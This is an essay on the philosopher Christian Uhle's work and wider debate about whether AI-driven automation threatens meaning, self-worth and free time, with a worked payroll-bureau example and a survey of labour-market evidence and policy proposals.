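# Christian Uhle on AI, automation and the future of human work

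## Uhle's work and his account of meaning

Christian Uhle, born in 1988, is a philosopher in Berlin who writes for a general public about meaning in life. He has done academic research on social transformations and now works mostly in public, giving lectures, writing guest articles and hosting event series. He was also philosophical adviser to "Streetphilosophy", a series on the Franco-German broadcaster arte. S. Fischer has published two of his books. The first, *Wozu das alles?* (2022, almost 500 pages), is a study of the meaning of life. In the second, *Künstliche Intelligenz und echtes Leben* (2024, about 300 pages), he asks whether artificial intelligence can help people live better.

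Many people look to their jobs for part of what makes their lives worthwhile. Automation, the transfer of tasks from people to machines, can remove a whole job or only some of its tasks. The work at stake is mainly paid work, for which German has a separate word, *Erwerbsarbeit*. The term excludes caring for a parent, volunteering, studying and hobbies, however much effort they take.

### Meaning in an ordinary job

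"What is the meaning of life?" can be a question about whether human existence has a purpose, given by a god or by nature, that holds for everybody. It can also be a question about what makes a particular person's life worth living, which philosophers usually call meaning *in* life. This may differ from person to person, and a life can have more or less of it.

Uhle's first book, called *What's it all about?* (2022) in English, covers both the meaning of life and meaning in life. Its subtitle describes a journey to the meaning of life, but according to the publisher's summary, the result is that every person can find meaning in life. The same shift appears in *How to Find Meaning in Both Life & Work* (2023), an episode of the podcast *Big Careers, Small Children* in which Verena Hefti interviews Uhle. The show notes begin with the question of whether someone who feels a lack of purpose should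 look for the meaning of life at all, then turn to how people can increase the meaning they find in life and at work. Only meaning in life can increase in this way, because changing jobs would not give anyone more of whatever purpose humanity may have.

A payroll clerk at a building firm might wonder what all her spreadsheets are for (the example is not Uhle's). She may be asking about the meaning of life, in which case her job is irrelevant, because a surgeon or a bricklayer could ask the same question and would need the same answer. But if she is asking about meaning in her own life, the answer depends heavily on details such as whether the bricklayers need her to get the figures right so they can pay their rent, whether she likes her colleagues, and what else she has going on.

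The summary of the 2022 book lists the workplace among the occasions on which people run into such questions, alongside death, fate and crises such as the pandemic. So a job can be where a person starts to doubt as well as where she finds meaning. The summary adds that offers of meaning are now everywhere and that it is getting harder to tell well-founded answers from nonsense. The wording is the publisher's, but it implies that if some answers are nonsense, feeling that an activity is meaningful isn't enough to make it so. Suppose the clerk's employer puts up a poster saying that everyone at the firm is "building tomorrow". She may find it stirring even if it gives her no good reason to think her work worthwhile. If the summary is right, philosophy, with help from psychology and sociology, can help her judge whether it does.

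The one direct quotation in the show notes adds that people experience different types of meaning and have different sources of meaning. The notes define neither term. On the most natural reading, a source is the activity, relationship or commitment from which a person draws meaning, and a type is the kind of meaning she gets from it. The clerk's sources might be her job, her daughter and a choir. The job gives her the sense of being useful to others, and perhaps the satisfaction of doing something difficult well. The choir gives her that satisfaction too, along with company. Sources and types therefore don't match up one to one, which matters for whether less paid work would mean less meaning. A colleague with the same job may draw almost no meaning from it and a great deal from restoring motorbikes.

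People also get recognition and self-worth from jobs, and both are easy to confuse with meaning. Recognition is the regard that other people, or society at large, give someone for who they are or what they contribute. The clerk gets some when a foreman thanks her for sorting out his overtime, and some, less warmly, through her salary and job title. Self-worth is her own sense of her value. It may depend on recognition, but she may also be thanked all week and still think little of herself, or be quietly proud of work that nobody notices. An activity can also be meaningful without providing much of either. Someone who looks after a confused and ungrateful relative may get no recognition and little confidence from it, and may still regard it as the most worthwhile thing she does.

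### Why so many jobs are unfulfilling

The podcast directly addresses this question. Its show notes contain the questions of why so many jobs are unfulfilling and what a person can do about it in practice, but no answers, so Uhle's own diagnosis has to come from the 57-minute recording. The first question presupposes that a great many jobs are unfulfilling, and the notes include no figures for that.

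His remark about types and sources of meaning is compatible with different diagnoses of why a job lacks meaning. The job may not suit the person. Payroll is useful work, but if the clerk cares about making things or being outdoors, it offers her the wrong type of meaning, though her colleague might thrive on it. The job itself may also be at fault. If she spends half the week compiling reports that no one opens, a more suitable clerk would find them just as pointless. She can deal with a bad fit by changing jobs, but only the firm can stop asking for the reports. Or the job may be tolerable and the problem may be that she expects it to provide meaning, when someone with several sources of meaning may not need her job to be one of them.

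The show notes address the practical question to "you", the individual listener, which suits a podcast about careers. They leave open how much of the remedy Uhle would assign to employers or the state.

### The book on artificial intelligence

*Künstliche Intelligenz und echtes Leben* (2024) broadens Uhle's focus from the individual to society. On its English page for the book, titled *Artificial Intelligence and Real Life*, S. Fischer asks whether AI can help us lead a "meaningful life". The question in the German description is about a better life ("ein besseres Leben"), which is slightly different. Software that spares the clerk an hour of checking tax codes makes her day better almost at once. Whether it makes her life more meaningful depends on whether she found meaning in the checking and on what fills the hour instead.

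According to both descriptions, Uhle examines the promises people make for new technology and asks where they open up real possibilities and where they lead us astray. The descriptions name three such promises: smart apps will give us more time for what matters, online dating will connect us with more people, and an AI will offer relief and company at any hour. They set these promises in a near future of personal AI assistants, virtual partners and networked household objects. In a line the publisher quotes from her *Welt am Sonntag* review, Marie-Luise Goldmann similarly says that Uhle takes prominent AI promises apart and weighs how far each could improve the world.

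None of the three promises is about employment. The promise of time is the closest, because time saved by a machine may be time saved at work, but the descriptions are about apps and everyday life and don't mention jobs or wages. A few paragraphs of sales copy are weak evidence of a book's contents, though they do suggest that S. Fischer did not sell it as a book about the labour market. The German National Library classifies the 2024 book under social sciences, sociology and anthropology, and lists meaning in life, the conduct of life and philosophy as subject keywords for *Wozu das alles?*.

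The published praise is mostly for how the book is written. Ulla Jürgensonn of the *Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger* found that Uhle makes very complex connections understandable, in a pleasantly calm tone. Vera Linß, on Deutschlandfunk Kultur, called the book very inspiring and said it helps get the debate going, and Goldmann found it entertaining and unbiased. The publisher chose these quotes to sell the book, so we can't tell from them whether the reviewers had objections, and none of them assesses an argument about work. Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology, comments more on the book's substance in an endorsement printed with the German description. He takes Uhle to show that AI can and will contribute to a good, "analog" life, provided that we use it properly. Even with that important condition, his verdict is more hopeful than the publisher's own text, which gives equal space to how the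 promises mislead.

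## Would less paid work take away meaning and self-worth?

Suppose AI does much of today's paid work and everyone still has a secure income. The building firm now needs its payroll clerk one day a week, or not at all, and she can pay her rent either way. Her secure income removes the most obvious harm of losing a job, but two others remain. She might lose a source of meaning, because getting everyone's wages right helped make her life worthwhile. She might also lose self-worth, because the people around her value one another for their jobs and she now has little or no paid work.

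Someone who loses paid work might lose her sense of meaning but keep her self-worth, or the reverse, and each loss would need a different remedy. A new activity might replace the lost meaning, but it won't by itself change what the neighbours think of people without jobs.

S. Fischer's summary of Uhle's 2024 book doesn't cover whether less paid work would take away meaning or self-worth. The notice for an evening with him at Literaturhaus Hamburg's *Philosophisches Café* is more relevant. In it, the organiser asks whether AI promises a way off the hamster wheels of everyday life, but doesn't include Uhle's reply, and the phrase could also refer to chores outside paid work. According to the notice, Uhle asks in the book whether and how the promises of AI are connected with a basic human longing for meaning. This doesn't show what he thinks would happen to that longing if people did less paid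 work.

### The argument from other sources of meaning

The show notes of *Big Careers, Small Children* do supply a starting point, the remark that people have different sources of meaning. An argument about paid work could run as follows, though only the first premise comes from the podcast:

1. People draw meaning from different sources.
2. Paid work is one of these sources, and for many people it is not the only one.
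3. If incomes are secure, less paid work leaves more time for the others.
4. The others can provide at least as much meaning as the lost work did.

The conclusion is that less paid work need not make people's lives less meaningful. The premises show only that people could have as much meaning in their lives after the change as before, not that most people would.

Several philosophers defend a similar view, and Scripter (2026) quotes some of them in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* before disagreeing. One of them, John Danaher, defines work as performing a skill for economic reward and argues that it isn't the only place to achieve excellence, contribute to society, find community or gain status. He says people already do all of this in hobbies and voluntary activities, and would do more of it if they didn't have to spend so much time earning. Mark Coeckelbergh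 jokes that if jobs were the only thing of value, we should smoke more and get fatter, since illness creates jobs. His joke is a good reply to anyone who treats employment as the supreme value, but it doesn't show that what people get from their jobs is replaceable.

Danaher also claims, more boldly, that work is on balance bad for people and that automation would free them for better things. The argument about sources doesn't depend on this claim, since someone can think the clerk's job is good and still think she could live as meaningfully without it.

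The fourth premise depends on what meaning is. In *Meaning in Life in AI Ethics*, the philosophers Nyholm and Rüther (2023) write that their field broadly agrees that meaning is good for its own sake and involves an orientation towards something beyond oneself. Their typical examples are raising children wisely, a romantic relationship that works, volunteering for a charity, showing others a refined skill, advancing science and making art. Most people who do these things don't do them for a wage, which gives the argument some support. If paid work were the main source of meaning, we would expect it to feature more in the list.

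But the conditions Nyholm and Rüther set out for AI to add meaning are quite demanding. AI can be what they call a "meaning-booster" if it takes over activities that keep people from more meaningful ones and leaves the more meaningful ones alone. If it takes over a meaningful task and the person has nothing meaningful to do instead, the result is a "meaningfulness gap". The clerk gains if software takes over the tax codes and she spends the afternoon with her daughter, but not if software also takes over the things she would have done with the afternoon.

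They imagine a day on which the second condition fails. A person's job consists mostly of monitoring AI systems and agreeing to what they recommend. After work, an app suggests sending flowers to a partner and offers a menu of affectionate messages, and a chatbot replaces a phone call to a friend. Extra free time would do this person little good, because the same technology has left less to fill it with. The person also still has a job, so counting the hours of paid work would miss most of the loss. The economists Tyson and Zysman, whom Scripter cites, have a similar worry about the labour market. They expect that there will probably be enough jobs but doubt that there will be enough good ones.

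### Why other sources may not make up the loss

Scripter accepts that life outside work offers plenty of meaning but denies that this settles the matter. His argument concerns a period in which AI has put many people out of work while a large part of the population still has jobs. It rests on what he calls thick subjectivism, the view that a person's own history and her society's history shape the activities that give her life meaning. Payroll, for example, means something to the clerk because she has done it for twenty years, learned it from someone she admired, and knows which of the bricklayers will ring on a Friday about overtime.

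On this view, other sources of meaning can fail to help her in two ways. She may be unable to take them up, because her social world and her sense of who she is limit what can become meaningful to her. Wood carving, for example, is a rich pursuit but may mean nothing to her. Or she may take up something new and find it worthwhile, but still not get back what she lost. Bereavement is a useful comparison, though Scripter doesn't rely on it. A widower who makes good friends at a walking club has gained something real, but the friends don't make up for the loss of his wife.

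Two earlier writers, Kim and Scheller-Wolf, object that praise of life outside work can become an excuse for ignoring what unemployment does to people. Scripter agrees but thinks the problem lies deeper, since even someone who knows exactly how good the alternatives are may be unable to live by them. Losing work quickly and on a large scale makes this worse. A person who loses one source of meaning can usually rely on the rest of her life while she recovers, but when a whole trade disappears within a few years, she also loses the colleagues and customs that gave the work its meaning.

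The objection is strong against the claim that, because other sources of meaning exist, nothing important is lost. It is weaker against the conclusion above, which concerns how meaningful a life is overall. The clerk can lose something irreplaceable and still have as meaningful a life as before, because she gains something good in a different way. Ruling this out would require showing that irreplaceable losses also make a life less meaningful overall, and for many people they may not. The objection should also weaken over time, because it applies to people who have already built their lives around a job. Someone who grows up with little paid work will form attachments to other things. Scripter recognises this limit by confining the argument to the transition.

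Not everyone would accept thick subjectivism, either. If some activities are worthwhile whatever a person's history, caring for a grandchild is valuable whether or not the grandparent has grown into the role. But according to an influential theory by Susan Wolf, which Nyholm and Rüther summarise, a meaningful life requires both things of objective value and a person's love of them or engagement with them. Nobody can engage with a pursuit on command, so much of the worry about access remains even if the value of the alternatives doesn't depend on anyone's past.

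A further objection, about the activities themselves, draws on Danaher and Nyholm's argument that automation can create "achievement gaps", in which people no longer play a crucial part in producing something valuable and so can't count it as their achievement. According to Scripter, Rüther and Knell add that AI may take away the value of the process as well as the result, leaving "striving gaps". Suppose the clerk kept doing the payroll by hand after the software had already done it. Her figures would be right, but her effort would serve no purpose, because the bricklayers would be paid anyway.

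Striving gaps threaten activities done for the sake of a result that a machine can deliver, whether or not anyone pays for them. Computers have played chess better than any human for decades, but people still devote themselves to the game because a player wants to win by her own thinking, and a machine can't do that for her. Similarly, a flawless recording of the same piece doesn't make the clerk's choir rehearsals superfluous. Volunteering is more exposed. Someone who drives pensioners to hospital does it so that they get there. If self-driving cars take them instead, she is in the same position as the clerk with her hand-written payroll, unless the pensioners mainly wanted the company. The sense of being useful to others is harder to replace than the satisfaction of doing something difficult well.

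Uhle's best reply would start from his remark about sources, though the rest of the argument does not appear in the podcast notes. Scripter's point about history applies to the rest of a person's life as much as to her job. The clerk's daughter is already at the centre of the clerk's life, and so, in a smaller way, is the choir. Neither is a substitute source of meaning proposed to her after she loses her work. If the firm cuts her week, she can give more time to attachments that are as thick as her attachment to payroll, and perhaps thicker, without having to build a new identity from nothing.

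That works well for people who have such attachments and whose jobs meant little to them, and less well for a colleague who loved the work. It doesn't help someone who has put nearly everything into a career and may have no second thick source of meaning to fall back on. More time doesn't always bring more meaning either, since an extra hour with a teenage daughter is worth less if she would rather be out with her friends. The reply also works better if people keep some of their work. A clerk who still does the payroll on Mondays keeps her colleagues and her usefulness to the bricklayers, both of which she would lose if she lost the job altogether.

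### Self-worth and the norm of having a job

Other sources of meaning do less to protect self-worth. The clerk can find singing meaningful even if nobody else cares about it, but she can't decide by herself how other people regard her. The technologist and investor Lee, whom Scripter quotes, says a regular paycheck signals to people that they are valued members of society who contribute to a common project. A secure income from another source would replace the money but not the signal. If everyone receives the same payment whatever they do, the clerk can't infer from it that anybody needs her.

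Lee also expects people to feel obsolete as they watch machines easily outperform them at skills they have spent their lives mastering. This can do the same harm without anyone losing a job. The clerk may keep her full salary and her colleagues' respect and still think less of herself when the software closes the month's books in four seconds.

Other activities can provide some recognition. Cordasco and Véliz, whose reply Scripter groups with Danaher's, suggest civic affairs and games as alternative bases for pride and self-worth. The thirty singers in the clerk's choir may well admire her voice while people in general still believe that adults ought to have jobs. She will meet that belief at the bank and at school meetings, and she may share it. Gordon and Gunkel, whom Scripter also quotes, fear that during the transition people will see being without work as "a deficiency and a problem"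 rather than an opportunity, because work has been so central to identity and self-worth.

If they are right, much of the damage comes from the social norm rather than from the lack of work itself. Retirement offers a way to test this. A person who moves from unemployment into retirement has no job before or after, so her days may look much the same, but society no longer expects her to work.

The economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb used this comparison in *Changing Identity: Retiring from Unemployment* (2014). Using data from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which surveys the same people every year, they compared people's life satisfaction before and after retirement. People who had been unemployed became more satisfied when they retired, while those who retired from a job showed little change on average. The economists attribute the difference to identity, because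 retirement moves an unemployed person out of a group whose norm she was failing to meet and into one whose norm she meets without doing anything.

This is good evidence that being without a job is worse for people in some social positions than in others. It is less direct evidence about self-worth, because the survey question was about satisfaction with life as a whole, and retirement can change other things too. A pension may be larger or more dependable than unemployment benefit, and a pensioner no longer has to apply for jobs and be rejected. Any of these could make someone more satisfied with her life even if nobody's opinion of her had changed.

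If giving up paid work always took a lot of meaning out of people's lives, one would expect their satisfaction to fall when they retired from a job, but on average it hardly changed. This fits the argument from other sources fairly well. It doesn't refute Scripter, because an average can hide people who were badly hurt, and a person can be as satisfied as before and still miss something that nothing has replaced. Retirees have also had years to anticipate leaving work, unlike a clerk who loses a job to new software.

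How far this applies to a society where everyone works less depends on whether the norm changes along with the hours. Unemployed people today are a minority, and many of them are short of money and did not choose their situation. If everyone worked two days a week and had no money worries, the clerk would no longer stand out, and her position would be closer to the pensioner's than to that of an unemployed person today. But if some people lose all their work to AI while others stay fully employed, as Scripter describes, the norm may well survive, and those without jobs would fall short of it even on a comfortable income.

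The comparison with pensioners has a weakness even in the better case. People tend to think pensioners have earned their rest, usually after decades of work, and part of the respect they receive may depend on that. A thirty-year-old who has only ever worked two days a week has no such record. Her neighbours might still respect her if they all work as little as she does, or they might continue to admire people who find a third day of work.

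## How a good society should use the time that AI saves

Depending on what happens to the hours that AI saves, everyone may work a little less or a few people may lose their jobs altogether. Uhle examines the more hopeful outcome as one of several promises in his 2024 book. His publisher, S. Fischer, words it like an advertisement: "More time for the essentials thanks to smart apps!" The slogan combines two claims, that the software saves time and that the people who used to spend that time can use it for something they care about more. The publisher's summary doesn't give Uhle's verdict on either claim.

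The first claim can be true even if the second is false. Peter Kirchschläger, a professor of theological ethics in Lucerne, says that surgeons could have more time to talk to patients if robots take over some of the operating. But current debates about health care make him doubt that anyone would still be willing to employ a person for those conversations. His interview is part of *99 %*, a cover story by Kromp and Gulnerits (2025) in the Austrian magazine *News*.

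### Why saved time can turn into more work

Hans Rusinek, who studies work at the University of St. Gallen, calls one way this happens the "efficiency trap". In an interview with Böttcher (2023), *Menschen, die nicht gehetzt wirken, gelten als suspekt*, he says the popular advice to deal at once with anything that takes under two minutes is practical but doesn't save time, because people only make their tasks smaller and fit more of them into the same day. His point also applies to AI, though he isn't talking about it. If software drafts the payroll clerk's emails in seconds, she may answer forty a day instead of fifteen, and many of the recipients will write back.

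He also thinks people fill their time without anyone telling them to. A presentation or a research paper is never quite finished, so people substitute feeling rushed for feeling that they have got something done. Being busy also looks better to others. When Rusinek stopped accepting appointments before two in the afternoon, people told him reproachfully that he must have time on his hands. His other evidence is a University of Virginia experiment in which people sat alone with their thoughts for up to 15 minutes and could give themselves mild electric shocks, which two thirds of the men and a quarter of the women did. This is weak support for a claim about work because the participants had nothing else to do, whereas someone with a free Friday can garden, spend time with family or use a phone.

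Habit is only part of the explanation, because an employee usually can't take the time she saves as free time. If her contract is for 40 hours and she finishes her work on Thursday, she still has to work on Friday.

### Ten employees and a fifth less work

Imagine a payroll bureau, invented for illustration, with ten employees who each work 40 hours a week at €30 an hour. Together they work 400 hours and earn €12,000. After paying its suppliers, the bureau has €20,000 a week to divide between wages and the owner. New software then cuts the hours needed for the same output by a fifth, to 320. Leaving aside the price of the software, the owner's main choices look like this:

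| | Hours per week | Value added | Wages | Left for the owner | Wages as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 400 | €20,000 | €12,000 | €8,000 | 60% |
| 32-hour week, same weekly pay | 320 | €20,000 | €12,000 | €8,000 | 60% |
| 32-hour week, same hourly pay | 320 | €20,000 | €9,600 | €10,400 | 48% |
| Two people dismissed | 320 | €20,000 | €9,600 | €10,400 | 48% |
| 25% more output | 400 | €25,000 | €12,000 | €13,000 | 48% |

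With the software, the bureau can produce its old output in 320 hours a week, but it still has to choose how to use the time saved. Ten people could work 32 hours each, or eight people could work 40. The bureau could also combine a shorter week with more output, for instance by having all ten people work 36 hours and produce 12.5% more.

Only the 32-hour week at the same weekly pay gives the staff free time without cutting their pay, and it leaves the owner worse off once she has paid for the software. She therefore has little reason to offer it unless she fears that her staff will leave or a union pushes her. If she keeps hourly pay the same, she saves €2,400 a week whether she shortens everyone's hours or dismisses two people. The choice makes a large difference to the staff, because either ten people each lose €240 a week and gain a day off, or two people lose their jobs and €1,200 a week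 each. She gains most from the extra output, provided that customers want it at the old price. If rival bureaus buy the same software, prices will probably fall and customers will get much of the gain.

The owner does not decide alone. In Germany, contracts and collective agreements set the length of the working week. Employees in a firm of this size can elect a works council, which has a say in how the hours are spread across the week but not in how many there are. Parliament decides how easily the owner can dismiss people and what state support the two would receive if they lost their jobs. The general law on unfair dismissal usually applies only to firms with more than ten employees, so this bureau could let two people go more easily than a slightly larger one could.

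German trade unions have taken up the question of who gets the gain. Their research foundation, the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, released the podcast _Wie profitieren Arbeitnehmer*innen von KI?_ (2025), in which Christina Schildmann and the sociologist Florian Butollo discuss how employees can benefit from AI and whether it could strengthen their power. The two versions of the 32-hour week in the bureau differ in how much power employees have.

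### What has happened to working time so far

The best evidence on whether workers keep the time that AI saves comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that chatbots were likely to affect and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Users saved an average of about 3% of their working time, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. Most used the saved time for other tasks, and fewer than one in ten reported more breaks or leisure. Neither earnings nor recorded hours changed noticeably in any of the occupations.

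So far, the second half of the promise has failed more clearly than the first. But an hour a week is easy to absorb, and nobody renegotiates a contract over it. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, and AI has become far more capable since. Saving eight hours, as in the bureau, would force a decision about how to use the time.

*AI and the Extended Workday* (Wei Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used diaries in which Americans recorded how they spent their time between 2004 and 2023. It found that people in occupations more exposed to AI came to work longer and have less leisure. The effect was stronger where competition was fierce and workers had little bargaining power, as one would expect from the table. The study measured exposure by occupation, so it doesn't show that each person who worked longer was using AI. In *Working at the Speed of AI* (2026), the philosopher Aaron Schultz quotes a friend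 who writes code with AI every day and says, "I feel like I work more, not less." Schultz rightly calls this anecdotal.

People who lose their jobs to AI also have more free hours, but this is hardly the free time they were promised. In *A coming age of leisure is a dangerous myth*, the philosopher Adrian Johnston expects AI to take jobs without giving people more free time, because true leisure has to be shaped by different forces from those that shape work and profit.

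Employment figures don't yet show a general collapse. The German Federal Statistical Office counted an average of about 46 million people in work in 2024, a record. Registered unemployment passed three million in August 2025 for the first time in ten years, but the German economy had been weak for years, so the rise can't simply be attributed to AI. National totals can also hide losses in particular groups. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that US employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. The bureau's owner could similarly avoid dismissing anyone by not replacing the next two people who leave, but two applicants would then miss out on jobs they never knew about.

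Forecasts range widely, partly because some count jobs and others count tasks. The World Economic Forum, whose 2025 report Kromp and Gulnerits summarise, expects 92 million jobs to disappear worldwide by 2030 and 170 million new ones to appear. Kirchschläger refers to studies predicting that 50%, or even 70 to 80%, of paid professional tasks will disappear. His figures can be consistent with the Forum's, because the same loss of tasks can lead to different job losses. In the bureau example, software always takes over a fifth of the work, but either no jobs or two are lost. Kirchschläger's conclusion also requires that employers mostly choose dismissals and that new jobs don't make up for them. He believes this because the new systems are built to replace people, but the percentages alone don't establish it.

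Labour's share of income, the national counterpart of the table's last column, would show whether employees are getting their part of the gain. According to the International Labour Organization's *World Employment and Social Outlook* (September 2024 update), the global share fell by 0.6 percentage points between 2019 and 2022 and then stayed flat. Chatbots can't have caused that fall, since ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. Even a clear drop would be little evidence about free time, because in the bureau the share falls from 60% to 48% whether the owner dismisses two people, expands, or shortens the week and cuts pay to match.

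### What Uhle asks for

A society that wanted people to have more time for what matters would have to choose among these outcomes. S. Fischer's descriptions of Uhle's book give a more fulfilling life and a good future as the aim, but no rule for choosing. They contain no proposals for shortening the working week, replacing lost wages or recognising care and voluntary work.

There is slightly more material on control over AI. Literaturhaus Hamburg's announcement of its evening with Uhle contrasted people who hope that AI will bring "a revolution in freedom" with others who fear it will take away their say, and asked how we can make these technologies our own without being controlled by them. This is also a general aim, and the wording is the organiser's rather than Uhle's. Shorter hours would not guarantee such control. The bureau's staff might work 32 hours with every minute scheduled by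 software, whereas in a 40-hour week they might still decide for themselves what to hand over to it.

Uhle wrote none of these texts, so he may have proposals that they don't mention. His podcast remark that people have different sources of meaning is a reason to prefer the 32-hour week to dismissals, though he may not draw that conclusion himself. With the shorter week, all ten people in the bureau would keep the job as one source of meaning and have an extra day for the others, whereas dismissals would take the job away from two people and give the other eight no more time. This argument doesn't settle who should pay for the extra day.

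### Kirchschläger's basic income in return for service

Kirchschläger has a specific proposal, the Society-, Entrepreneurship-, Research-Time Model (SERT). He thinks politicians should stop pursuing full employment, and that a large fall in paid work could be good because people would have more time for other important things. Under SERT, people would receive a basic income high enough to live in dignity, not just survive. In return, they would be required to do "society time", which means something useful to society in a field they choose. Entrepreneurs, researchers and people working on innovations would be exempt. The University of Lucerne's *'AI' will eliminate up to 70 Percent of all Professional Tasks* (2025) announces the book in which he sets out the model.

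He wants taxes on data-based services to pay for it and regards the global minimum tax on multinational companies as a first step. In the bureau, the owner who dismisses two people saves €2,400 a week. A tax that took half of this would provide €600 a week for each of them. But if most of the €2,400 goes to a software company abroad, the German state can't easily tax it, so his plan depends heavily on international agreement. Kirchschläger expects pressure for such an agreement to grow quickly once more people are out of work than welfare systems can support. In 2025 he said this would happen in about five years. He was still calling for new taxes and a conditional basic income in an interview listed in the University of Lucerne's *AI Must Be Disarmed* (2026).

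Kirchschläger wants to attach a duty, society time, to a basic income to preserve things that people now get from jobs: a structure to the day, a society that grows together, and practice in dealing with people they haven't chosen. He trusts people to use their time sensibly and doesn't share the fear that they will otherwise do nothing, which is the usual reason for such a duty. Society time might also help with self-worth, because a payment in return for service, unlike an unconditional one, could show the clerk that somebody needs her.

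However, the service may come to resemble a job. If the clerk has to spend two days a week at a refugee centre to receive her income, she is doing something close to paid work for the state. The exemptions also create a ranking of activities. When an interviewer asked Kirchschläger whether a brothel owner would be exempt, he acknowledged that people would disagree about the social value of such a business, but said he would interpret the rule very generously out of respect for entrepreneurship. Someone who looks after her confused father at home has at least as good a claim to exemption, but his answers leave unclear whether caring for one's own family would count. He also doesn't specify in the interview the amount of the income, the number of hours, or what would happen to someone who refused to serve.

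Kirchschläger mainly adds to Uhle's question by addressing income. The two people the bureau dismisses gain little from more time for the essentials unless someone pays their rent. He also wants international law to control AI, objecting that a few technology companies now drive its development without a democratic mandate. He proposes a UN agency, modelled on the one for atomic energy, that could penalise human rights violations, and an emergency button that lets people stop a system. These measures would deal with dangerous products, but they would not give the bureau's staff a say in how the payroll software sets their pace.

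### Rusinek's defence of the workplace

Rusinek worries about the people who keep their jobs. In Baurmann (2024), *Das Hamsterrad ist kein innovativer Ort*, an interview for *ZEIT ONLINE*, he proclaims an "Anti-Anti-Arbeits-Club", a club against being against work. He sees no economic reason to work as much as people do now and says it makes sense to keep fighting for shorter hours, so the introduction overstates his view when it describes him as thinking little of working less. He objects that a four-day week currently seems to mean doing five days' work in four. Conversations at the coffee machine then disappear, and he values them because we don't choose our colleagues. Colleagues argue, put up with each other and find solutions, and he thinks a society needs places where this happens.

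How well the objection applies to AI depends on how much time the software actually saves. If it saves the bureau a fifth, 320 hours of work fit into ten 32-hour weeks and nobody has to hurry. If it saves only the 3% that Humlum and Vestergaard found, 388 hours of work remain, and the staff would have to work about 21% faster to finish them in 320. An owner who believes the software's advertising and shortens the week too early would cause the compression that Rusinek describes.

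Even when AI really does save a fifth of working time, staff can lose their breaks if the owner counts only the time spent on payroll as work. One remedy is a 34-hour week in which each person has two hours with nothing scheduled. If weekly pay stays the same, this costs the owner no more in wages than a 32-hour week, but the staff give up two hours of their own time. Some would find that worthwhile. Others would rather go home, because they have children to collect or colleagues they can't stand. The case for time at the coffee machine is weaker for them, since they can also find friction with people they haven't chosen in a choir, a parents' association or Kirchschläger's society time.

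His other suggestions concern how people use their time. He thinks we are bad at cutting unnecessary work, and he praises companies that keep Fridays free of meetings or delete all their recurring ones. This advice is useful for AI too. Software could write the clerk's unread reports in a minute, but she would save more time by not producing them. Rusinek also asks managers to recognise part-time staff, and perhaps promote them, because they combine paid work with care. Firms could do this immediately, and it is a more concrete way to value unpaid work than anything in the publisher's account of Uhle's book.

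His view of meaning is close to Uhle's. He tells Baurmann that people need a "portfolio" of sources of meaning and that many companies would like to be the only source. But he would count some time at work as time for the essentials, because he thinks some of them happen there. If a society gave everyone the saved hours as time off, the remaining working hours could become more hurried and less sociable than before.

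Rusinek and Kirchschläger disagree most about who should act. Rusinek accepts that legislators and managers set many of the rules, but he doubts how much a free democracy can direct change from above and expects it to come from the way people work together. This is plausible for meetings and coffee breaks, which no parliament could regulate sensibly, but it offers little to the two people the bureau dismisses, because they no longer have a workplace to improve.
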